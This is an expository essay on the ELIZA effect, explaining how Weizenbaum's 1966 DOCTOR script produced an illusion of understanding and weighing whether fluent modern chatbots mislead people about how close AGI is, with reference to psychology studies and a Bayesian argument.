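# Conversational fluency, the ELIZA effect and the belief that AGI is close

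## The question and the terms it needs

Chatbots, programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, date from the 1960s, but they began to converse fluently on almost any subject only in the early 2020s. Many people who tried them concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI), very roughly a machine with a human's breadth of ability, was close. People have disputed that conclusion ever since. Some critics hold that fluent chatbots made people overestimate machine intelligence. In their view, the replies were grammatical and relevant, readers mistakenly saw understanding in them, and this illusion raised expectations of AGI. Their opponents hold that fluency was an early sign of abilities that critics had underrated, so the people who were impressed were broadly right, even if some had poor reasons.

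Bjarnason (2023), in *The LLMentalist Effect*, made the sceptical case that the apparent intelligence of large language models was in the mind of the user. The alternative he considered was that the technology industry had accidentally produced the beginnings of a new kind of mind, on principles nobody knows. By 2026 the debate had reached *Nature*, where four academics at the University of California San Diego argued that current systems already amount to AGI and other researchers replied that they do not.

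### The ELIZA effect

The illusion that the sceptics have in mind is named after ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966. The program played a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. The usual definition of the ELIZA effect comes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 book *Fluid Concepts and Creative Analogies*. Dillon (2019), in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, quotes him describing it as people's susceptibility "to read far more understanding than is warranted" into symbols, especially words, that a computer has strung together.

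Hofstadter's simplest example is a cash machine. A customer puts in a deposit slip, the screen shows THANK YOU, and the customer thinks that the machine is grateful. He called this case trivial, and the ones that worried him came from his own field. *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017) excerpts a passage about a program that supposedly drew an analogy between heat flowing through a metal bar and water flowing through a pipe. The program actually received a short list of assertions in a logical notation, such as that water is a liquid and that the pressure in a beaker is greater than the pressure in a vial. It had no knowledge connecting "liquid" or "pressure" with anything else, so these English words were only empty labels in the program. Readers saw the words, often beside a drawing of the apparatus, and filled in the physics themselves. Hofstadter thought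 that even sophisticated writers on AI made this mistake all the time, and that researchers benefited from it, mostly without intending to.

Sherry Turkle, the MIT sociologist who popularised the term, uses it more broadly. Boing Boing's *Eliza* (2011) gives her definition as the tendency to project feelings onto objects and "to treat things as though they were people". People can do this without believing anything false about the object. In *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, Turkle (2007) says that students confided in ELIZA because they distrusted the people who would understand them, and that their trust in the program had little to do with what they thought it would understand. She also describes a 2001 study in which thirty children, aged five to thirteen, met a humanoid robot called Cog. Its principal developer explained to each child how Cog tracked eye movements and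 imitated behaviour, and showed them the robot as a long list of instructions scrolling on a screen. Within minutes the children were again treating Cog as a playmate and competing for its attention.

The difference between Hofstadter's sense and Turkle's matters a great deal for a question about AGI. A child who tries to cheer up a robot with a broken arm is making no claim about what the robot can do, whereas someone who reads physics into a list of labels is making a claim about what the program can do. This second kind of mistake could lead to a wrong forecast.

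Hofstadter's phrase "than is warranted" assumes that somebody already knows how much understanding the program has. This was easy to judge for ELIZA, because the program was simple and Weizenbaum had published an account of how it worked, but it is disputed for modern chatbots. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, one of the replies in *Nature*, holds that the known mechanism of these systems is enough to explain their behaviour without bringing in understanding. Leon Bergen, one of the San Diego four, takes nearly the opposite view. Johnson, writing for the university, quotes him as saying that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. If Vannacci is right, crediting any present chatbot with understanding is more or less by definition an ELIZA effect, but if Bergen is right, calling it one assumes what has to be proved.

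Anthropomorphism underlies both senses. It is the habit of attributing human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human. People do this even with things that use no words, such as cars and the weather. The ELIZA effect in Hofstadter's sense is the special case triggered by a computer's words.

### What a modern chatbot is

The chatbots that reopened the question run on large language models (LLMs). An LLM is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers, that learns from a great deal of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). To write a reply, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again.

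Training of this kind produces a model that continues text, which is different from answering questions. Given a question, it may well continue with three more, because its training text includes lists of questions. Developers therefore add fine-tuning, in which they train the model further on selected examples, or on human ratings of its replies, to change how it responds. Fine-tuning contributes a good deal to what makes a chatbot feel like a partner in conversation, such as its courtesy and its apparent interest in the user. A warm manner is therefore rather poor evidence about what happens inside the model, since the developer could have trained it to be curt.

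### What counts as AGI, and when

In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026), a linguist and prominent critic of the AI field, warns that discussing AI without working definitions risks incoherence. She thinks the term "artificial intelligence" is itself harmful, because grouping protein folding, chess, translation and text generation under one name creates "the illusion of something that can learn flexibly", when they are separate, purpose-built systems. Even if one doesn't accept all of this, her warning applies especially to AGI, because the same machine can qualify under one definition and not under another.

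Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A definition by Morris and colleagues requires both broad generality and performance that matches or exceeds human levels. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes and criticizes both. It objects that Hassabis's definition leaves out physical tasks such as walking, and, in response to Morris's, that no system with finite resources could perform well at everything. It concludes that a definition should measure how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

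*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. It counts an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of ability tests. The list includes general knowledge, reading and writing, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

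The breakdown shows that a model can write well and still lack other abilities. GPT-5 earned all ten points for both reading and writing and mathematics, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. GPT-4 already had six of the ten points for reading and writing when it had zero for on-the-spot reasoning, so someone who judged it by its prose would have overrated it badly on this scale. It would also have been wrong to treat that zero as a lasting limit, because GPT-5 then scored seven for the same kind of reasoning. The totals deserve less weight than the individual scores, because the researchers chose equal weighting to favour breadth, and different weights would give other totals for the same answers. The scores also stop at models from 2025.

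The San Diego four use a different standard. As Johnson summarises their argument, general intelligence means breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each, at the level found in individual humans. It does not require perfection or mastery of every task, because no single person has either. They say current LLMs meet this standard. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the claim to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does, regardless of what it is made of.

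Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that the San Diego paper redefines AGI. They argue that the term historically meant robust and flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and cite Legg and Hutter's 2007 account of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a broad range of environments. They object equally to newer definitions that equate AGI with doing a large share of economically useful work. Marcus also signed the Hendrycks definition, which comes with a numerical estimate of how far GPT-5 was from AGI.

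Even a definition with a score leaves gaps. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performing well when prompted by a person is enough. This matters to anyone who imagines AGI working on its own.

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some stated substitute for it, will arrive, so all of these disagreements affect it. The four San Diego researchers think AGI has already arrived, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues place it at some unknown point in the future. They disagree partly about the machines and partly about what the word means. Someone whose timeline shortens after a conversation with a chatbot may have changed their view of the machines or only their definition of AGI.

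### Four judgements

A person who comes away from a chatbot impressed may have reached any of four conclusions:

- The system seems human. Its text could pass for a person's.
- The system is conscious. It has experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in Tiền Phong's *Liệu AI thực sự có 'ý thức'?*, an article in a Vietnamese newspaper, counts colours, smells, emotions and thoughts as examples.
- The system is competent. It gets things done. Seth describes intelligence in this way, as achieving complex goals by flexible means, and he adds that its link with consciousness in humans does not show that the two always go together.
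- AGI is close. This is a forecast about future systems, which may work quite differently from the one on the screen.

Suppose an office gives all its staff the same chatbot. The receptionist exchanges messages with it for a week, believing it is a new colleague who is bad at the job. The accountant finds that it reconciles the books faster than she can, but thinks of it as just a tool, like a spreadsheet. A clerk finds it stilted and useless for his work but is sure that it suffers when he closes the window. The director thinks it clumsy and lifeless, but still expects AGI within five years because of how fast computing power has grown. Each holds a different one of the four judgements and none of the others.

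Real cases are messier, but the same distinctions apply. In 2026 the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins published two essays about his long conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. He had told Claude outright that it was conscious. Gleick, in *Your Chatbot Is Not Your Friend*, considers this a plain case of the ELIZA effect, but he also notes that Dawkins certainly knew he was uploading text to cloud servers. Dawkins wrote that he forgot, while talking, that he was dealing with a machine, which describes a feeling rather than a mistake about the facts. He judged Claude conscious and very intelligent without ever taking it for a human being, and neither judgement is a forecast of AGI.

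Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026) reports a German study that found a similar separation under more controlled conditions. Ten people read short self-descriptions by humans and by chatbots, rated each writer's personality, and guessed which writers were machines. They guessed right about 83% of the time, yet could still pick out traits such as openness and conscientiousness in the chatbots' texts. A text can therefore convey a personality to readers who can usually tell that a machine wrote it. Because the researchers had asked for the personality ratings, the study does not show that the readers believed there was a person behind the text.

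Bjarnason's choice between a new kind of mind and an illusion in the user looks less compelling once we separate whether a system has a mind from what it can do. The choice leaves out a system that has no inner life but is good at many things. A critic can be right that users imagine a mind in the chatbot and still be wrong about the chatbot's abilities.

### The AI effect

Errors in the other direction have a name as well. The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described it as a recurring feature of AI research, and chess is the familiar case. People long regarded good chess as a mark of intelligence. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics answered that it had relied on brute force. Reading printed characters and transcribing speech went the same way, from central problems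 of AI to ordinary engineering. A well-known quip, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", appears in Hofstadter's earlier book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, so the author of the standard definition of the ELIZA effect had also recorded its opposite. (His own opinion of LLMs shifted between GPT-3 and GPT-4.)

Changing the standard can be a reasonable response to evidence rather than a bias. Deep Blue depended heavily on searching through moves, and people learned from its victory that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. A change is suspicious when the only objection to the old test is that a machine has passed it. The easiest way to tell is to look at what people said the test would prove before anyone had run it.

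Both camps in the argument over AGI complain of moving goalposts. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the criteria keep shifting as machines master tasks that people once thought required a human mind. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that enthusiasts have lowered the standard to the point where good benchmark results meet it. Mikhail Belkin, another of the four San Diego researchers, suggests that people resist the idea of machine intelligence because it threatens human exceptionalism. He may be right about their motive, but that motive is not evidence that machines are intelligent.

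Even in the simple judgement of whether a conversation partner is human, judges can mistake people for programs as well as programs for people. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges chatted with programs and hidden people, each of the two people was rated "definitely a machine" by at least one judge.

### Dates

- 1966: Weizenbaum publishes ELIZA.
- 2020: OpenAI introduces GPT-3, an LLM that can write long passages of fluent text.
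- 2022: A Google engineer says publicly that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, is sentient. In November OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4. Bubeck and colleagues claim to see "sparks" of AGI in it because, as *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts, it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.
- 2025: In a Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must say whether the partner is a human or a machine, judges take OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they do the actual humans.
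- 2026: *Nature* publishes the San Diego authors' claim that AGI has arrived, and the replies to it.

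## How ELIZA gave the impression of understanding

ELIZA ran on a time-shared mainframe at MIT. The user typed on an electric typewriter, which printed the reply in capitals. The program's replies depended on a script, a separate file of rules that anyone could edit. The script that made it famous, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) printed the script and described the program in enough detail for others to rebuild it. He wanted the description to disenchant people. Once somebody explains a program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer decides he could have written it himself.

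### The algorithm

A script is mostly a list of keywords, and each keyword can have a rank. The program looks up every word of the user's text, and if it finds several keywords, it tries the one with the highest rank first. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". Both "I" and "everybody" are keywords, but a reply based on "I" would only repeat the statement back to the user. DOCTOR ranks "everybody" higher, so the program can ask who in particular the user is thinking of. Weizenbaum chose this ranking because people who say "everybody" or "always" usually have a specific person or event in mind.

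During the same scan, the program swaps pronouns, changing "my" to "your", "me" to "you", and "you" to "I". It also cuts the text to a single phrase. When it reaches a comma or a full stop, it deletes everything before that point if it has not yet found a keyword, and everything after it if it has.

Each keyword has decomposition patterns, templates that split the phrase into numbered pieces. A 0 in a pattern stands for any number of words, including none. Each pattern has a list of reassembly rules, which are replies with gaps for some of the numbered pieces. The program uses these rules in order, so it doesn't repeat one until it has used them all.

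If the user types something without a keyword, the program usually prints a stock remark such as PLEASE GO ON, but it may instead print a reply it stored earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, DOCTOR makes a second reply from that sentence and stores it. The program uses the oldest stored reply first.

### One sentence from input to reply

In the paper's sample conversation a young woman types: "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The published script handles this as follows.

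1. The program looks up "Well", which is not a keyword. It then reaches the comma and, having found no keyword so far, deletes everything up to that point.
2. It finds "my", which has rank 2, and changes it to "your". It changes "me" to "you", a plain substitution with no rules attached. The text is now YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.
3. "My" is the only keyword, so the program tries its patterns. The first requires "your" followed somewhere by a family word such as "mother" or "father". "Boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words, and the pattern fails.
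4. The second pattern, (0 YOUR 0), fits any text that contains "your". It splits this one into an empty first piece, the word YOUR, and a third piece, BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.
5. The first reassembly rule is (YOUR 3), meaning the word "your" followed by the third piece. The program prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.
6. The program also picks one of four memory rules at random and stores a second reply, which asks whether "that" has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come.

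Much later in the conversation, after some remarks about her father, she types only "Bullies." This is not a keyword, so the program prints the oldest reply in its queue, which is the stored question about her boyfriend. This makes it seem as if the therapist had seen a link between her father, bullies and the boyfriend.

The program's replies about her family also come from simple rules. When she mentions her mother, it replies with a request to hear more about her family. When she says that her mother takes care of her, it replies with a question about who else in the family does. She answers "My father", and it prints YOUR FATHER. These replies come from the first, second and third rules on the list for family words, though they read like a therapist patiently following a thread. Each one responds only to the sentence just before it. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum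 (1967) told readers that any continuity they had noticed in this conversation, apart from the last reply, was "entirely illusionary".

### Why the therapist script worked

Weizenbaum's first idea was to have ELIZA play a barman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, a column based partly on interviews with historians of the program. He settled on a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who lets the patient lead and largely reflects the patient's statements back. In such an interview, the therapist can know almost nothing about the world without seeming stupid. If a patient says that she went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", she assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. She then credits him with knowledge, insight and reasoning that she has supplied herself.

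Before a first session, Weizenbaum also told users to imagine a problem of the kind people take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were really talking to one, and never to step out of that role. If they stepped out of it, the replies quickly got worse. A person who confided in DOCTOR was therefore doing what Weizenbaum had asked.

The illusion could also break. Weizenbaum thought that an odd reply might at first raise a user's opinion of her conversation partner, because she would invent a clever reason for it. But if she had to invent too many reasons, or if they contradicted one another, her whole picture of the partner would collapse.

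The program did contain some knowledge. The rule about "everybody" rests on a guess about how people talk, and the 1966 paper calls a script, loosely, a model of certain aspects of the world. But the guess was Weizenbaum's, and the program could use it only to choose a reply. His test of understanding was whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what it hears. ELIZA could not, because it discarded almost everything the user typed. If a man said that he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program could not detect the apparent contradiction. Weizenbaum hoped that a later version would infer that the man was widowed or divorced, or perhaps confused.

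In 1967 Weizenbaum accepted that programs could understand in a limited sense, though people tend to remember him as denying that machines could understand anything. By then he had written a second ELIZA that could store facts and calculate. In one demonstration, a user gives it the formula for the area of a sphere and asks for the area of a ball with a radius of 10. The program first asks whether it should treat the ball as a sphere, then gives the right answer. Weizenbaum wrote that programs like this "understood what they were being told". He meant well enough for the purpose at hand, and he thought that people understand one another only in this limited way too.

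### What Weizenbaum said he saw

The best-known story about ELIZA appears in the 1967 paper. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine, asked to try it one day. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room. In 1967 he told this story as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he drew a much stronger conclusion, that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in Berry and Ciston, 2024).

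The book describes other reactions that disturbed him. When he proposed setting up the system so that he could look through people's overnight conversations with it, they accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Psychiatrists suggested automating therapy. *Joseph Weizenbaum*, a University of St Andrews lecture summary of the book, records that some people believed ELIZA had solved the problem of getting computers to understand natural language.

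The stories about the secretary and the people who objected to having their conversations read show that people typed personal things into the program, which the role-play invited, but we can learn little from them about what those people thought the program was. The secretary asked Weizenbaum not to watch while she typed, perhaps about her private life. Somebody writing a diary would ask for the same without supposing that the diary understands. The people who objected to having their conversations read may also just not have wanted Weizenbaum to read them.

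The psychiatrists were interested because they thought such programs might be useful. Kenneth Colby, a psychoanalyst who had advised Weizenbaum on his earlier programming work, proposed using conversational programs with real patients. He could do this without believing that the programs understood anything, as long as he thought talking to them might help. Weizenbaum replied in print that the technical problems alone would delay this for a very long time. Of all the reactions to ELIZA, only the belief that it had solved language understanding is clearly an ELIZA effect in Hofstadter's sense, a mistake about what the program could do.

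### How reliable the record is

Much of this evidence comes from Weizenbaum, and a good part of it dates from years later. The 1966 paper says only that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. It doesn't say how many there were or what they had been told beforehand. The secretary's story was in print by August 1967, nineteen months after that paper. The accusations of spying come from Weizenbaum's book, published a decade after the paper. His description of psychiatrists as "instant converts", who kept urging him to develop the program for their field, comes from an interview that Berry and Ciston date to 1972.

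Weizenbaum kept telling the story of the secretary for the rest of his life, as The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* notes, but some details changed. In the 1967 version he was already in the room when she used the program, while in a late version he walks in on her using it. Sources also disagree about who named the Eliza effect. IEEE Spectrum credits Weizenbaum, but Berry and Ciston say the term came later.

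Gardner Quarton and two colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital ran experiments with ELIZA, using a slightly different script. In 1967 they reported that its plausible conversation often led to disputes over the computer's alleged intelligence. Their remark, quoted in Shrager's *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), is perhaps the best evidence available, since it dates from the time and doesn't depend on Weizenbaum. Evidently not everyone was under a delusion, since people argued about the program.

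The ELIZA archaeology project, a group of scholars and programmers, has been working through Weizenbaum's papers at MIT since 2021 and has tried to identify the secretary and the young woman of the sample conversation. Later writers often treat them as one person, though Weizenbaum never said that they were. For a time the researchers wondered whether either woman was real or a composite of several users. In August 2024 Berry and Ciston wrote that the group was now fairly certain of the secretary's name and was discussing how to acknowledge her. They have not named the young woman.

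The evidence for her conversation has turned out to be weaker than the evidence for the secretary. The archive holds several versions, some of which Weizenbaum edited by hand. In one from March 1965, she hopes to get along better with her father, and her mother doesn't appear at all. The wording became fixed only in the 1966 paper. Berry and Ciston think Weizenbaum probably assembled it from more than one conversation, while the Los Angeles Times column says he evidently wrote it himself. In either case, it is a demonstration of the program and not a reliable record of how a real user behaved.

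The program's half of the conversation is easier to verify, because anyone can check it against the published rules, as in the trace above. In 2021, the cognitive scientist Jeff Shrager and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley also found a printout of the original code. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they typed in most of it by hand, wrote some missing functions, and found one wrong character that made the program crash. On 21 December 2024 they had it running on an emulated copy of the original mainframe. When they typed "Men are all alike", the opening line of the famous conversation, it printed IN WHAT WAY, as it does in Weizenbaum's paper.

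The printout also shows earlier versions of DOCTOR. Hay (2024) compared them and found that Weizenbaum had added replies and corrected mistakes. For instance, the list of replies to questions beginning with "what" grew from three to nine. Hay had the impression that the program's lack of understanding became steadily better hidden, almost as if Weizenbaum had no plan.

### What the program was for, and how it spread

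Shrager thinks Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, a computer's words, not as a chatbot. He points out that the full title of the 1966 paper describes it as a program "for the study of" communication between people and machines. In the paper, Weizenbaum also proposes experiments, such as degrading the replies step by step to find the point at which a user stops believing a human is at the other end. An unpublished outline in the archive describes further planned work on how two partners can each feel understood when they have grasped only a fragment of what the other said.

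In 1962, before ELIZA, Weizenbaum published "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple program that played the board game gomoku. He remarked sourly that people who write "artificially intelligent" programs set out to fool observers, and that one could measure their success as the share of observers fooled multiplied by how long those observers take to catch on.

The case isn't conclusive. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, and the historian Pamela McCorduck, who interviewed him, wrote that he meant ELIZA to simulate or caricature a therapist. Lane and colleagues, Shrager among them, leave open whether he intended it as AI or as something closer to a parody of AI. Still, he was clearly interested in the illusion before ELIZA's users could have shocked him into it. The book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by members of the archaeology project, places the program among the many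 scripts people wrote for it, on subjects such as mathematics, poetry and France. In a review, Gleick notes the book's point that ELIZA already raised many of the same design questions as today's systems, including how far a machine should be able to influence its users.

Most people who have used "ELIZA" have used a copy. Soon after the 1966 paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote his own version in Lisp, the favourite language of AI researchers. It spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while the machine running Weizenbaum's program never joined that network. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed a two-page version by Shrager in BASIC, the language of the first home computers, and hobbyists typed it in and adapted it for decades. Hardly anyone saw the original code again until 2021. Only DOCTOR, the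 example Weizenbaum had chosen to illustrate his platform, became widely known, and it came to stand for the platform itself.

### ELIZA and the forecasts of the period

Gleick writes that ELIZA's success shaped the expectations of the young AI field. This is plausible in a loose sense, since many students and hobbyists first encountered AI through a copy of ELIZA. But the famous forecasts of human-level AI from those years were based on other things, and some were made before ELIZA was written.

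Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. In 1965, the year before the ELIZA paper came out in January 1966, he wrote in *The Shape of Automation* that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Simon was extrapolating from his own research. With Newell and Cliff Shaw he had written the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems from Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, and then a chess program and the General Problem Solver. He believed that people solve problems by using rules of thumb to search selectively through the possibilities, and that a computer could do the same. If that was right, better programs would gradually cover everything that people can think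 about.

Marvin Minsky, who had helped to start AI research at MIT, worked close to where ELIZA ran. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation. The evidence he gave in *Scientific American* in 1966 included one program that solved the geometric analogies found in intelligence tests and another that solved algebra problems written in English. He also expected programs to learn eventually to improve themselves. ELIZA is unlikely to have misled Minsky, because Weizenbaum's 1962 article credits him with the observation that behaviour looks intelligent to people who can't see how it is produced, and tends to stop looking intelligent once they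 can.

By Weizenbaum's account, Daniel Bobrow's algebra program, STUDENT, worked much like an ELIZA script. It matched patterns in English sentences and rearranged the pieces. But STUDENT turned the pieces into equations, and its solutions were either right or wrong. Minsky was therefore relying on a real ability, but it covered a narrow range of problems, and he wrongly expected that range to widen quickly. Simon made much the same error about chess, in which a computer did not beat the world champion in a match until 1997.

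A form of the ELIZA effect may also have contributed to these forecasts. The name General Problem Solver suggests far more than the program could do, and a program that "solves problems written in English" sounds like one that reads English. Hofstadter's heat-flow example is the same kind of mistake. But this explanation rests on how researchers described their programs' achievements and does not involve conversation.

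On this evidence, seeing understanding in a program and expecting AGI were largely separate in the 1960s. ELIZA's users confided in it, but as far as we know, none of them predicted AGI because of it. Simon and Minsky based their predictions on programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. The technology may partly explain the separation, since ELIZA could only converse and no program of the time could both talk about almost anything and solve hard problems.

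Weizenbaum also criticised his colleagues in the 1970s for overselling AI and failing to reach their stated goals in reasonable time, according to IEEE Computer Society's *Joseph Weizenbaum*. *Computer Power and Human Reason* allows that artificial intelligence may be possible, but mainly argues that people should not let computers make decisions that call for compassion or wisdom. It uses ELIZA as a warning about misplaced trust. Weizenbaum argued that if even educated people credit a technology with powers it doesn't have, the public decisions that follow will often be wrong.

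## Why people infer intelligence from fluent speech, and how far the inference misleads

People learn to infer understanding from conversation by talking with one another. The inference works fairly well among people, so the reactions to ELIZA were not simply foolish. But it can mislead people about machines, where the reasons it works may no longer hold.

### Speech as evidence about people

Psychologists have used vocabulary to measure intelligence for over a century. The Wechsler scales, a standard set of intelligence tests for adults, include a vocabulary test in which people explain what words mean. Scores on it correlate with overall IQ at roughly 0.7 to 0.8, depending on the edition, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation is partly built in, because the vocabulary score counts towards the total, but vocabulary remains one of the best single indicators even after correcting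 for this overlap. The usual explanation is that people work out what most words mean from context, so those who reason well tend to learn more of them. Reading and schooling also matter.

Strangers can judge a speaker's intelligence to some extent by listening. *The Sounds and Sights of Intelligence* (Gifford and Reynolds, 2001) compared 13 visible or audible cues with speakers' measured intelligence and with observers' guesses about it. This design, called a lens model, shows which cues are related to intelligence and which ones observers rely on. Observers go wrong where the two differ. A 2020 meta-analysis by Breil and colleagues found such differences for competence in general. People judge competence partly by how fast someone talks, which is only weakly related to it, and by eye contact, which is not related to it.

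What a person says is more informative than how they deliver it. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and Soni, 2024), one group of people answered general knowledge questions and described pictures from categories such as cartoons and basketball. A second group read descriptions by two people at a time and decided which of the two knew more. With very little information, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Readers who knew little themselves relied on the number of specific statements, whether or not these were true, while better-informed readers judged people less knowledgeable if their specific statements were false.

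People can also reasonably infer wider knowledge from a single obscure fact. Someone who knows a rare thing about a subject usually knows the common things too, because people learn those first, so even a listener ignorant of the subject can make a decent guess at how much the speaker knows. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text in no such order, so it may get the obscure fact right and a basic one wrong.

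However, a large vocabulary isn't quite the same as fluency. Nearly all adults speak their native language grammatically and to the point, whatever their IQ, so a listener can infer little from this basic fluency about who is cleverer than whom. The listener can infer that the speaker has abilities nearly all speakers share, such as the ability to learn a new job or notice that a plan has failed. Judging whether a chatbot has general intelligence at all depends on this second kind of inference. The correlation between vocabulary and IQ is only indirectly relevant, because it concerns differences between people.

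### Where speech and ability come apart

Brain damage can remove much of a person's language and leave their reasoning largely intact. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. The men could not reliably understand sentences whose word order shows who did what to whom, but they could do arithmetic that also depends on order, including subtraction and sums with brackets. Cases like this are strong evidence that thinking does not depend on language from moment to moment. But they show intelligence without fluency, so they don't test the assumption made by someone impressed by a chatbot, that fluency requires intelligence.

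Williams syndrome comes closer to supporting the sceptics, who doubt that fluent speech shows general intelligence. People with this genetic condition are missing a small piece of chromosome 7, and most have a mild to moderate intellectual disability. In the 1980s and 1990s Ursula Bellugi and her colleagues described teenagers with the syndrome who told vivid stories, full of unusual words, but could not copy a simple drawing. Some writers took this as proof that language can develop normally while general intelligence does not. Later research found a much smaller gap between the two. Language is a relative strength in Williams syndrome, but it usually lags behind that of other people of the same age, and grammar in particular is often no better than the person's general ability would predict. A listener may still overestimate how well someone with the syndrome copes alone.

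Fluent speakers can also seem to know things that they don't. In a study published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly introduced an actor to an audience as Dr Myron L. Fox, an expert on applying mathematics to human behaviour. They had coached him to give a warm and funny lecture on game theory and the education of doctors, full of double talk, invented words and contradictions. The lecture had 55 listeners across three groups, mostly mental health professionals and educators, and most rated it favourably. The study had no comparison group, and the listeners were not experts on game theory, so it cannot show how much the performance added. It does show that educated people can rate an empty lecture favourably when it is delivered confidently.

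Shana Carpenter and her colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment in 2013. Students watched one of two short videos in which an instructor explained the same scientific idea. In the fluent version she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke without notes, while in the other she slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version believed they had learned more, but they had not. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) pointed out that a brief video is a poor substitute for a real lecture. *The Effect of Instructor Fluency on Students' Perceptions of Instructors*, by Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, used a 22-minute lecture and found that students rated the fluent instructor higher but were not consistently more confident in their own learning. *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*,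 by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues, found the extra confidence again. The finding that fluency adds little or nothing to learning has therefore held up better than the finding that students think it helps them learn.

These lecture studies are often cited as a warning about chatbots, and they are relevant to users who trust a smooth explanation, but they measured what students thought of their own learning and of the teacher, and nobody asked how intelligent the teacher was. The actor who played Dr Fox was ignorant of game theory but presumably as capable as other adults of finding his way home or learning a new part. In each study the fluent speaker was a person, with most of the abilities that people have. We cannot use evidence about people to estimate how often something without those abilities would talk fluently, because until recently there was hardly anything of that kind to observe.

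### The inference in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows why this missing number matters so much. Let G mean that a system has general intelligence, and F that it converses fluently. Then

odds(G given F) = odds(G) × P(F given G) / P(F given not G)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how often general systems are fluent divided by how often other systems are.

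Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a new program has general intelligence, and is sure that any program with it would be fluent. If only one in 1,000 programs without general intelligence is fluent, the likelihood ratio is 1,000, and seeing that the new program is fluent raises the odds to 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If nine in ten are fluent, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the probability stays at about 1%. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the conclusion depends on how common fluency is among programs without general intelligence.

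| Share of non-general systems that are fluent | Probability that a fluent system is general |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 9% |
| 9 in 10 | 1% |

The top row would have been a sensible choice in, say, 2015. Programmers had been writing software for decades, and practically none of it could hold a conversation on any subject that came up. ELIZA could do so only while its users played the patient. Large language models changed this because training on human text would make them fluent whether or not they became generally intelligent. The record of older software was then no longer much of a guide to how often a non-general system would be fluent. Someone who kept using the old figure would badly overestimate the chance that a chatbot was general, even though their reasoning was sound and the figure had been reasonable a few years earlier.

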